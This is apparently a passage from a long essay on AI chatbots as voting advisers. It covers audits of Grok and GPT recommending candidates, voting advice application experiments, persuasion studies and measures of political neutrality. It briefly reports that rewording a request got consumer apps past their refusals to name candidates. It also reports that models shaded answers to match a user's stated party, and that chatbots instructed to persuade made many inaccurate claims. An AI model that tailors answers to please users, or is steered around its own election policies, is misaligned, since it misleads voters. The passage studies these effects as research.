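Those extra instructions can make a large difference. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports a study by Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh. Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor. It used the application programming interface (API), which developers use to build models into their own products, and demanded a single name without hedging. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. The two models chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races, which follows almost directly from the first two figures.

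The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer when Convovo asked them the same direct question. This was OpenAI's main objection to the study. "The API doesn't reflect the experience people have when they ask ChatGPT questions," a spokesperson said, adding that the prompt had explicitly demanded a recommendation.

OpenAI's claim holds for the direct question. But Parikh also found that rewording the request could get the consumer apps to name candidates, and that their choices largely matched the earlier ones. Other companies can build voting tools on a model through developer access, and those tools may recommend candidates when the app would not.

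Anthropic raised a similar objection to a different audit. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes tests of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which found frequent errors about voting rules, many of them Claude's. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers ran part of the testing through the API. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar. Whether API results carry over to the apps seems to depend on the question. Using the API may make little difference when a user asks about a registration deadline, but Convovo's own check shows that it makes a large difference when a user bluntly asks for a name.

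Convovo's recommendations were all unconditional, since the models had no information about the voter. If 1,000 undecided voters asked for advice, and half of them fitted each party, GPT-6.1 Sol's rate would mean recommending a Democrat to 485 people who fit the Republicans and a Republican to 15 who fit the Democrats. The argument from equal influence predicts this harm, and most users are protected from it because the consumer apps refuse to make recommendations.

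Whether Grok declined depended on whether it could search the web. Parikh reran 30 of the races with web search off. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 24, a Republican in one, and declined in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concludes that GPT's preference comes from its training, and Grok's from what it searches for and finds. With search on, Grok cited X in 41% of its answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%.

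After naming candidates in race after race, the model refused in 27 of 30 races, too large a change to attribute to chance even in a small sample. The cause is less certain. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* reports that every request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), which the researchers could neither see nor remove. That hidden text may include instructions on how to search or handle politics. Grok's developer did not comment.

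### How often anyone asks

Anthropic's usage data suggest that few voters ask for a recommendation, which would make all this matter less. Financial Express reports that the company analysed 250,000 US conversations with Claude from 21 to 27 September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% (about 1,275) were specifically about elections or voting, and 0.01% (about 25) asked Claude to recommend how to vote. That is about one request for every fifty conversations about elections.

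Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that only 3% of political conversations in Anthropic's data for April and May ended in advice or a recommendation of any kind, while nearly half produced an explanation. The share of conversations about politics rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May, compared with states that voted later.

Anthropic's figure of one in fifty is far below Yale's 36% and the 40% of Pew's election users who wanted suggestions on how to vote. However, Yale and Pew counted people, while Anthropic counted conversations. A voter who asks factual questions in ten conversations and requests a recommendation in an eleventh counts as one person who asked, but only one of the eleven conversations counts as a request. Yale's participants also knew they were in a study and used chatbots every week, while Anthropic's sample dates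 from more than a month before the election. Anthropic's figure also depends heavily on how it sorts conversations. Taylor's request for progressive voter guides, for example, might be classified as a search for information, even though it ended with advice to vote for Bass.

If requests are this rare, a company that recommends candidates can't distort many votes or help many voters avoid a poor match. But Claude's users may not be typical, and requests presumably become more common in the last week before the election, when people have a ballot in front of them.

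### What uneven withholding does to the case for it

A rule can be right even if companies apply it badly. Princeton's first audit helps the case for withholding, because it shows that a company can almost completely stop its assistant from naming candidates, at least in reply to a single question. The case for withholding is strongest for unconditional recommendations, and the consumer apps already come fairly close to withholding those. The main exception is Grok, at 14%.

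The evidence on conditional recommendations is much less favorable to those who want assistants to withhold recommendations. If the reason for withholding is that a few companies should not advise millions of voters, assistants have to withhold recommendations from nearly everyone. Withholding them only from people who ask one short question does little good. A government or company that wants assistants to withhold conditional recommendations as well would have to test assistants in long conversations, because ChatGPT could get an almost perfect score on single questions while still giving recommendations to most users who share their views.

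Uneven withholding also treats voters unequally. Someone who knows how to describe her politics, or who tries again after a refusal, gets a recommendation, while someone who accepts the first refusal gets none. Nobody seems to have measured who gives up, but people with little interest in politics are likely to, and they stood to gain most from Gemini's advice in Atkinson and Saproza's test. Always declining would at least treat these voters alike, as would always asking about a voter's views and then giving her a match.

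OpenAI's election page doesn't promise that ChatGPT will avoid naming a candidate before the polls close, or that it will match any voter who explains her views to a candidate. Without such a rule, outsiders can't easily tell whether Yale's 79% is a serious failure, as it would be under the first promise, or whether the remaining 21% is, as it would be under the second. A voter whom ChatGPT turns away also can't tell whether the refusal reflects a policy, a malfunction or the way she worded her question.

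## What voting advice does to voters' knowledge and choices

Whether it matters that ChatGPT declines to advise a voter depends partly on how its advice would have affected her. On the aggregative view, accurate advice should move people to parties closer to their own positions. The deliberative view implies that simply matching people with a party will teach them little and give them no reason to rethink their positions. Defenders of the autonomy-based view expect people to adopt a recommendation they cannot check, even when it is wrong. Experiments bear on all three predictions, but most test VAAs, or chatbots that gave information or made arguments rather than recommending a vote.

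### A matching tool in a British election

For *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues surveyed the same British voters four times around the 2024 general election. In the second survey, which 3,350 people completed, half had to use a voting advice application called WhoGetsMyVote before they could finish and collect their payment. The application compared their opinions on 25 issues with experts' ratings of the parties' positions and ranked the parties. The other half answered the same 25 questions but saw no ranking. The researchers could therefore compare people who saw a party ranked first with people who would have seen the same party first if they had been shown a ranking.

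| Effect on the top-ranked party | Straight after use | Three days later | After the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close it seems on policy (0–10) | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Likelihood of ever voting for it (0–10) | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Share intending to vote for it, or who did | +3.7 points | +3.0 points | +1.6 points |

The effects faded, but a third of the change in perceived closeness was still there almost two weeks later. The last figure in the table, for actual votes, could be due to chance, but it averages two very different groups. People who had already decided how to vote did not change at all, while undecided voters became 6.7 percentage points more likely to vote for their top match. If 1,000 undecided people used the tool, about 67 more of them would vote for their top match.

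British voters also have more reason than most to ignore a match, because a small party often has no chance in their constituency. About 14% of the sample said they had voted tactically. When Germann and colleagues counted the party these voters preferred instead of the one they voted for, the average effect on the vote rose from 1.6 to 3 points and was no longer easily explained by chance. The effect may well be larger in countries with proportional representation, where most VAA users live, but one British experiment can't establish that.

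Paid participants may take a result more seriously than people who choose to use a VAA. Germann and colleagues checked this on the public version of the same tool by asking some users about their party preferences before they saw their results and others afterwards. Among about 29,000 users, the top-ranked party gained roughly half as much as in the survey.

Germann and colleagues describe the change in perceived closeness as a gain in knowledge, but the question measures agreement with the tool. The change is a gain in knowledge only if the tool's ranking is right. If the experts had put a party in the wrong place, users who believed the ranking would have changed their answers just as much.

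Jacobs, of the University of Antwerp, avoided this problem in an experiment with 2,308 young voters in Flanders by asking them to place a fictional party on the left-right axis. Those who had used a VAA did better. No VAA ranking could have included this party, so they must have learned something about which positions tend to go together. This understanding is modest, but it is more than the deliberative critics of matching would lead one to expect.

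### Why earlier studies disagreed

Before these experiments, Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz's *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications* pooled 55 effects from 22 studies with 73,673 participants in nine countries. It found strong evidence that VAAs affect turnout and vote choice, but only modest evidence that they increase knowledge, almost the reverse of what most experiments have found.

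The estimate for turnout is an odds ratio of 1.87. The odds of voting are the share of people who vote divided by the share who don't. If 70% of non-users vote, their odds are 70/30, or 2.33. Multiplying by 1.87 gives 4.36, which corresponds to a turnout of 81%. An 11-point rise would be a remarkably large effect for a ten-minute questionnaire.

A more likely explanation is that many of the pooled studies compare people who chose to use a VAA with people who didn't. Suppose a VAA has no effect on anyone, and 90% of people who are interested in politics vote, compared with 60% of everyone else. If 80% of users are interested but only 40% of non-users, turnout is 84% among users and 72% among non-users. The odds ratio is then

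$$\frac{0.84/0.16}{0.72/0.28} \approx 2.04$$

A tool with no effect on turnout would therefore look as if it raised turnout by more than the pooled estimate. Researchers can adjust for interest in politics, but only as well as their surveys measure it.

Studies that avoid this problem find little effect on turnout. Germann and colleagues found none in either of their experiments. In *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?*, Benesch, Heim and colleagues used the fact that Smartvote arrived in Swiss cantons at different times. Its arrival did not change turnout, and no party seemed to benefit. But voters split their ballots more often, picking individual candidates instead of accepting a party's list.

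Older experiments probably underestimated the effect of voting advice applications (VAAs) on vote choice. *Do online voter guides empower citizens?* (2020) is typical in reporting that VAA use increased knowledge of party positions but changed neither turnout nor votes. Researchers usually invited some people to use a VAA and compared them with people they hadn't invited. In a German experiment that Germann and colleagues cite, 65% of the invited group used one, but so did 29% of the others. The invitation raised use by only 36 points, so a 6.7-point effect of using a VAA would have appeared as a 2.4-point difference between the groups, which is easy to miss in a small sample.

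Most of these experiments also counted how many people switched parties, but had no data on what the VAA had told each person. If ten people leave a party because the VAA ranks another one first, and ten who were about to leave it stay because the VAA ranks it first, the number of switchers is unchanged, although the VAA affected all twenty. When Germann and colleagues analysed their own data by counting switchers without using the advice each person received, the effect on party preferences disappeared.

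Before Denmark's 2019 election, researchers asked 1,496 people how they intended to vote, sent them to a candidate-matching tool, recorded its advice, and asked again straight afterwards. People whose result conflicted with their intended party were 16 percentage points more likely to change their intention than those whose result agreed with it. Of those who changed after conflicting advice, 63% moved to a party the tool had recommended, while 27% moved to no party, for instance by becoming undecided. People who started out undecided were the most inclined to follow the advice. Some others stayed with their party but switched to a different candidate on its list. The advice wasn't randomly assigned, and people whose views didn't fit their party may have been less attached to it to begin with. But the exercise took a median of 13 minutes, so hardly anything except the advice could have changed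 their minds.

Garzia and colleagues describe a typology of users that helps explain why the effects on whole electorates are small. Most users are "checkers", who are fairly sure of their vote and want to see whether the tool agrees. The "doubters", who have no clear party preference and are the most open to persuasion, are the smallest group.

### Chatbots that explain

*Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) reports three experiments, aimed at young adults, that tested a "VAA Bot", a language model that draws on official party documents. The bot increased participants' knowledge of party positions but had weaker effects on their vote preferences and opinions of the parties. One of the researchers, Sevi, told Macdonald (2026) that they had found "little effect on party preference or voting intention".

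This may reassure someone who fears that chatbots steer voters, but it is harder to interpret on the aggregative view. The participants may already have supported the right party, or they may have learned the positions without working out which party suited them, as a recommendation would have done for them. The experiments may also have missed a small effect, since even a VAA that ranks the parties moved British votes by less than two points on average.

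The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether chatbots mislead voters and found that using them improved people's political knowledge. Its paper, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, reports a survey of 2,499 UK adults around the 2024 election, in which 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, said they had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice. In the paper's randomised trials, 2,858 people rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, researched two of the topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again. On the topics they had researched, their belief in true claims rose and their belief in false claims fell. The gain was almost exactly the same with either tool, even when the chatbot was instructed to be more persuasive.

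These results are better evidence of learning than the self-ratings in Zhu and colleagues' German trial. But they come from short sessions with a few models, and claims about vaccines are better documented than a small party's position on pensions. A chatbot can do well on vaccines and still make the errors that Dormuth and colleagues found on party positions.

Downs thought voters stay ignorant because getting information is burdensome. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, a chatbot that answers questions about ballot initiatives, and had participants make bids that revealed how burdensome they found it to get more information. BallotBot made no difference to the average bid. It reduced the perceived burden for people who knew little beforehand, but only if the researchers had told them how well they had done when they first used the bot. Perhaps people who know little about politics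 need some evidence that a tool works for them before they find it worth using.

None of these chatbots took sides, and people seem to have noticed. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas around the 2024 election. Those who used the chatbot rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased, said they were more likely to vote, and felt more warmly towards supporters of the other party. An intention to vote is weak evidence of turnout, though. In Germann and colleagues' experiment, the VAA raised that intention among people with little interest in politics, but the effect soon vanished.

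### Chatbots with orders to persuade

In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published experiments in which chatbots changed people's political opinions much more. The researchers had instructed the models to change people's minds, which a voter asking for the best match has not requested. Press coverage sometimes treated the results as evidence about asking a chatbot for advice despite this difference.

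AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes the *Nature* experiments, in which David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned people to chat with a bot that promoted one candidate or the other. In the experiment with more than 2,300 Americans, two months before the 2024 US presidential election, a bot promoting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, reports that the bot promoting Trump moved Harris voters 1.5 points towards him, and that shifts among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections were about ten points.

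Rand told the news agency AFP that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, changed which candidate they would vote for (The Straits Times, *AI chatbots can influence voters, studies show*). These were stated intentions rather than votes. A third of the persuasive effect in the United States remained after a month.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the *Science* paper, reports three experiments on what makes a model persuasive. UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The preprint counts 76,977 participants, but a summary of the research, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, gives 42,357, perhaps because some people took part more than once. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average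 and moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

In these experiments, giving a model personal information about the participant, which many people worry it will exploit, added less than one point to the shift in opinions. Telling it to argue from facts and evidence had a larger effect. Models with that instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points.

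Models also made more errors when they made more claims. GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when its instructions emphasised facts, and 78% of the time otherwise. In an average conversation, a model made 5.6 checkable claims, about one of which (16%) was inaccurate. Under the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, it made 22.1 claims, between six and seven of which (29.7%) were inaccurate.

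The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. Most of what a persuasive chatbot tells people is true, so they can learn from it even while it pushes them in one direction, which makes the AI Security Institute's results less surprising.

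A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), suggests that AI can be more persuasive than even elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) suggests that it can change behaviour as well as the opinions people give in surveys. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up a long and demanding political discussion with a chatbot outside a study. Voters who ask for advice might be an exception, because they started the conversation and want something from it.

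These experiments are relevant to the worry about manipulation because they measure how much a company, or anyone else who could change an assistant's instructions, might influence voters. They are much less relevant to an assistant that compares a voter's views with the parties' positions and reports the result. Such an assistant could still mislead voters, but estimating how often would require tests of how accurately it matches them to parties, not experiments on models instructed to persuade.

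### Advice without an order to persuade

Experiments on plain advice are scarce. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some talked it over with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. In the final sample of 572, people preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they chose to give. A donation is a poor model for a vote in one respect, because someone deciding how much to give mostly has to consult their own values, whereas an undecided voter may not know which party shares hers. Learning that could change her vote without anyone persuading her.

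Researchers do not yet seem to have run an experiment that randomly gave some voters an AI assistant's voting recommendation and then recorded how they voted. The Yale study has so far looked only at what people asked and how the assistants responded, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Atkinson and Saproza obtained voting advice from Gemini, but no voter received it.

Germann and colleagues' figure of 6.7 points for undecided voters may be the best available guess at the effect of an assistant's recommendation. An assistant could have more influence because it explains its answer and replies to doubts. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. An assistant could also have less influence, if voters trust a chatbot less than a ranking from a tool built to give voting advice.

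### Telling help from manipulation

Even a perfect count of changed votes wouldn't settle the main dispute, because it couldn't distinguish a tool that matches voters to parties correctly from one that invents its scores. For example, each might move 67 of 1,000 undecided voters to the party it recommends.

In *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)*, Epstein, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how invented match scores affect voters' choices. They gave 773 American voters short descriptions of two men hardly any of them had heard of, Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, the main candidates for prime minister of Australia in 2019. The participants chose one, took a political quiz and were shown how well each candidate supposedly matched their answers. In two of the three groups, the scores ignored the answers and gave one candidate 85% and the other 25%. The control group saw 42% for both. The number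 of people backing the favoured candidate rose by 75.5%. If 100 people had started out evenly divided, about 88 would have ended up supporting him. When the researchers asked participants whether anything about the experiment had bothered them, nobody mentioned bias.

This is close to what the autonomy-based view predicts, though the conditions were ideal for producing the effect. The participants had no loyalties, no stake in the result and no other information, and Epstein and colleagues have no evidence that the effect lasts. Participants also never saw the candidates' answers, and comparing those with their own would have given them a good chance of spotting the fraud. Quizzes that were hard to read produced a larger shift (88.7%) than easy ones (63.5%), so people may rely more on a score when they haven't fully understood the questions. If so, explaining the statements, as some chatbots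 inside VAAs do, could protect voters as well as inform them.

An experiment that combined the two designs could measure whether voters can tell good advice from bad. Researchers would give some people an accurate match and others a deliberately wrong one, both with reasons, and compare how many follow each:

$$D = P(\text{follow} \mid \text{accurate advice}) - P(\text{follow} \mid \text{wrong advice})$$

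If 60% of voters follow accurate advice and 55% follow wrong advice, *D* is only 5 points, and the voters are mostly deferring. If only 15% follow the wrong advice, *D* is 45 points, and they are using the advice as one reason among others, as Mraz thinks they should. To avoid misdirecting real votes, researchers would have to give wrong advice only about a past or foreign election, or correct it before polling day.

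Knowing how often people resist wrong advice is useful only if we also know how they respond to good advice. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT cited the consensus among economists to try to correct people's economic misconceptions. People who thought the model was politically biased were harder to persuade, so their suspicion helped them keep beliefs that were probably false. A general warning about bias might lower both terms in the formula and leave *D* unchanged.

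For the deliberative view, the natural measure is whether voters can give reasons for their choice and state the best case against it. But voters may be repeating reasons the assistant supplied, so researchers could also test whether the choice depends on those reasons. If a voter says she chose Party B for its rent policy, they could ask what she would do if the party dropped it. If she would still choose Party B, the policy probably wasn't her reason. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a normative benchmark for the influence of language models on users' views. One such standard could be whether an assistant moves people's views in the same direction as a deliberative poll on the same question.

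Researchers could also test voters later, without the assistant. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with an AI made people less likely to believe false news but no better at recognising it afterwards. Voting advice might similarly improve one vote but leave the voter just as dependent on the assistant at the next election. That would matter little on the aggregative view if the assistant were still available and accurate, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who wants citizens to judge for themselves.

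Finally, researchers could tell voters exactly how the assistant arrived at its recommendation and let them choose again. Voters who changed their choice because of an accurate match would have little reason to change it back, whereas most of Epstein and colleagues' participants presumably would have changed back if they had learned that the scores were fake. This test comes closest to separating influence that voters would accept from influence that works only while they don't know about it.

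## What neutrality could mean when an assistant is asked how to vote

The fake match scores in Epstein and colleagues' experiment were not neutral, because they favoured one candidate whatever the participant had answered. A neutral answer is harder to define when a real voter asks an assistant for advice. People use "neutral" in at least six senses, and an assistant that is neutral in one sense may have to be partial in another.

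The simplest meaning of neutrality is silence, where the assistant names no party. OpenAI chose this before the 2024 US presidential election. Atkinson and Saproza quote its statement that it had instructed ChatGPT to "not express political preferences or recommend candidates even when asked explicitly". A less restrictive meaning is equal treatment, which Anthropic calls even-handedness. The assistant may discuss every party, but in the same tone and depth.

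Neutrality could mean recommending each party equally often. It could also mean applying one open procedure to every voter, as Wahl-O-Mat does. A more ambitious standard is that the assistant should have no effect on the election result. Finally, political theorists ask whether a tool can be neutral about what democracy is for, since even offering to match someone with a party assumes that voting is about policy preferences.

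### One hundred voters

An example with invented numbers illustrates the conflicts. Suppose Party A fits 60 of 100 voters best, Party B fits the other 40, and everyone follows any advice they get. To recommend both parties equally often, the assistant must recommend B to at least 10 of A's voters. If it gives no advice, people rely on what they already know, and some choose the party that fits them less well. If 5 of A's voters choose B and 12 of B's choose A, Party A gets 60 − 5 + 12 = 67 votes.

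| What the assistant does | Votes for A | Votes for B | Voters choosing the wrong party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches every voter accurately | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Names A and B equally often | 50 | 50 | at least 10 |
| Names no party | 67 | 33 | 17 |

More people end up with the wrong party under silence than under equal naming. But many of the errors under silence cancel out, so A's total is 7 votes from the accurate result, compared with 10 under equal naming.

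Whether silence affects the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an election without assistants, silence changes nothing and accurate advice reduces A's total by 7 votes. If the baseline is an election in which everyone votes for the party that fits them, accurate advice changes nothing and silence gives A 7 extra votes. Anyone who wants an assistant to have no effect is therefore asking for silence under the first baseline and accurate advice under the second.

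The philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he concluded that neutrality of effect was impossible, because institutions such as schools inevitably influence society. An assistant that millions of people consult is in much the same position, because it too will influence society.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) add in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that doing nothing implicitly favours the stronger side. That is true in the example, but not in general. If a fifth of each party's voters chose wrongly, A would lose 12 votes and gain 8, so silence would favour the smaller party. Which party silence favours depends on how many voters each party has and how well informed they are.

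Recommending every party equally often is hard to defend once the voters' views are known, because how often each party should be recommended depends on those views. In Atkinson and Saproza's test, equal shares for all seven parties would have given the AfD about 14% of the recommendations, compared with 19 to 20% under the expert model and 29% from Gemini.

An assistant can recommend each party the right number of times and still give people the wrong advice. If it told 10 of A's 60 voters to vote for B and 10 of B's 40 voters to vote for A, it would recommend A 60 times and B 40 times, but it would misadvise 20 people.

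### What the companies' tests measure

AI companies mostly test for equal treatment. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair covers one topic from opposing sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. The tasks range from persuasive essays to funny stories. An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the model answered both prompts with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score.

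Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on this measure, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A Claude model does the grading, which could bias the scores, but GPT-5 agreed with its judgement of individual pairs 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time.

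A high average can hide serious failures because every topic counts equally, no matter how much voters care about it. If 95% means that 95% of pairs passed, about 68 pairs failed. With nine pairs per topic, a model could fail completely on seven topics, including immigration and abortion, and still get that score. Anthropic acknowledges that the test doesn't weight topics by importance, focuses on American politics and examines only one answer at a time.

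OpenAI instead tests its models with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded in ways that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. An AI grader checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing to engage without good reason. OpenAI found that its models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones. Strongly charged liberal questions affected them most.

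OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones.

Neither test measures whether a recommendation matches the voter's views. Suppose a left-leaning and a right-leaning voter each receive three courteous paragraphs, equally good evidence and the name of a party. The answers could get full marks for equal treatment even if the left-leaning voter disagreed with the party recommended to her on most of the issues she had raised. The grader would have to compare her views with the parties' positions to notice the mistake. OpenAI's test also excludes web search, which assistants often use to find those positions.

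Covering candidates in equal depth can conflict with accuracy. ChatGPT, for example, found little about Rachel Fetty Anderson's position on immigration. In such a case, an assistant should say less about that candidate than about an opponent with a detailed programme.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a similar paired method to check whether a model's sentiment and helpfulness stay the same for subjects such as Obama and Reagan. This method also measures how a model treats opposing subjects, so it doesn't test whether the model would recommend the right candidate to a particular voter.

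### Letting both sides judge

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that the companies' tests don't ask people what they think and don't rigorously define terms such as "balance" and "bias". They also call the tests proprietary and opaque, which is unfair to Anthropic because it published its dataset and grading instructions. They propose looking for the answer that people on opposing sides approve of as much and as equally as possible.

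Suppose 30% of each side approve of a refusal, 72% and 70% approve of a balanced answer, and 85% and 25% approve of a one-sided answer. The refusal is perfectly equal, but the balanced answer is more popular with both sides, so the refusal drops out. Stray and colleagues call the answers that remain the Pareto frontier: no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Among these, they choose the answer with the smallest gap in approval:

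$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

Here *P* is the frontier, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval of an answer *y*. In the example, the balanced answer wins with a gap of 2 points.

In the study, 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 divisive issues. Answers with one short paragraph for each side got similar approval from both, with an average difference below 5%. Their approval was less than 10% lower than that of answers telling people what their own side thinks. The usual answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama were more popular with liberals on average, while Grok's were not. Claude models can therefore score around 95% on Anthropic's test and still sound somewhat liberal to the public, because the test and the study measure different kinds of equal treatment.

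This standard works well for explaining an issue, but it is hard to apply to voting recommendations. Party B's supporters may dislike any answer that tells someone to vote for Party A, even if A is plainly closest to that person's views. Perhaps they would approve if they could see those views and how they compare with the parties' positions. Stray and colleagues didn't test this, but it would be a useful experiment.

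### One procedure for every voter

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine preferences, defines neutrality precisely and in a way that suits a matching rule. A rule is neutral between two options if swapping them swaps their results and changes nothing else. Wahl-O-Mat's scoring meets this definition. If Parties A and B swapped all their answers, they would also swap scores, and no other party's score would change.

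Researchers could test an assistant in the same way, by giving it a set of positions under real party names and then swapping the names. An assistant that kept recommending the same name would be reacting to something other than the positions. The models that kept choosing the Japanese Communists among parties with the same policy would probably fail this test. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) suggests that VAAs are well suited to this kind of analysis, though much of the work is still to be done.

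A procedure can pass the test because it is the same for everyone and still help one party. If the editors choose only topics that suit A, for example, the procedure passes because B would have the same advantage if it held A's positions. Publishing the procedure mainly gives the other parties a chance to object.

Outsiders can't inspect an assistant's procedure in this way. Atkinson and Saproza suggest comparing its recommendations with a benchmark, such as a standard matching rule, so that people could have some confidence in the results without understanding how the model reached them. For voters who mainly want a good match, this is a reasonable substitute for inspection. It is less useful to a party that loses votes and wants to know why, because a benchmark can reveal a skew without explaining it.

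### Answers that change with the user

If the procedure has to be the same for everyone, it may seem unfair for an assistant to answer a Democrat and a Republican differently. A large MIT study gives some idea of how this happens. The team collected responses from a dozen models during the 2024 US campaign (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*). They put 573 questions to the models in 22 versions, almost every day from July to November (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*). Some versions began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic".

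The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how far apart the lists were. Every model's answers varied with the user's description, and GPT-4o's varied especially strongly with party affiliation. But the distance only measures how different two answers are, not whether either is wrong or unfair. Some of the distance was noise, because the models' answers fluctuated even when the question stayed the same.

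When asked about the healthcare debate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet told a self-described Democrat that Democrats want wider access and affordability, while Republicans favour market-based solutions and individual choice. It told a self-described Republican that Republican priorities include lower costs and more consumer choice. Each user learned that their own party wants cheaper healthcare, but not that the other party does too. Both answers may be accurate, yet they would give someone comparing the parties on cost different impressions.

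These models are all out of date. The researchers also used developer access and limited answers to about 100 words, which forced the models to leave things out. Princeton's 2026 audit of ChatGPT found only a small drift towards the user's party, so the problem may have shrunk, although the two studies measured it differently.

A fair recommendation depends on the voter's stated views, but an assistant should describe the parties the same way to every voter so that they all start from the same facts. Sarah Cen, who led the study, told Kulp that an assistant could begin with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation develop from there. For voting advice, this would mean setting out the parties' positions before asking about the voter's own. Later answers could still drift towards the voter's views, but the voter could compare them with the first one.

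The procedure also has to be the same for people who ask on different days. Cen and colleagues found a lasting shift in the answers of several Claude and GPT models on 3 September 2024, and couldn't trace it to any known update. The examples they checked were mostly small changes of wording. Still, a model that passes a test in August may give different answers in September, so a benchmark is useful only if researchers keep repeating it.

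### The picture of politics behind a match

Even a perfectly accurate and stable procedure would take a position on what matters in an election. In *Electoral Dioramas*, Fossen and van den Brink (2015) compare a VAA to a diorama, such as a miniature of a famous battle, in which someone has arranged every figure to present a particular view of the event. They argue that people are wrong to think of a VAA as a mirror in which voters see themselves among the parties.

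Fossen and van den Brink start from the fact that a VAA has to simplify an election, so its developers must decide which aspects are important. The user can see the statements, the parties' answers and the ranking, which they call the foreground. The background is a "picture of politics" in which voters have policy preferences and elections turn them into policy. Better wording or more accurate party positions improve the foreground, but they can't establish that elections are about policy rather than leadership or past performance, for example. What elections are about is a political question, so expertise in measurement can't settle it.

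EU Profiler, a VAA for the 2009 European elections, placed users and parties on a map with two axes, economic left–right and support for European integration. It included issues such as childcare subsidies and euthanasia, over which the European Parliament had little or no power. The developers could say that the parties campaigned on these issues, but someone else might want an election to be about what the elected body can decide. Statistics can show that the two axes describe how parties and voters behave, but they don't give an individual voter a reason to choose by those axes, as an adviser would.

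In a shorter article, *When using Voter Advice Applications, citizens should be aware*, Fossen and van den Brink criticise a British VAA for promising "No spin. No bias. Just facts." They accept that their argument doesn't make VAAs useless, but they worry that users may mistake one view of politics for the plain truth and so be misled by a tool meant to make them more competent.

The argument is convincing against claims to complete neutrality, but it is a weaker reason to refuse advice. A voter who asks which party is closest to her on policy has already decided to judge the parties by policy. If she only asks "who should I vote for?", an assistant that responds with a policy match makes that decision for her. It could instead ask whether she wants to judge by policies, the government's record or the candidates' competence. But if each conversation then presents politics differently, critics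 will find the conversations harder to examine than a published questionnaire.

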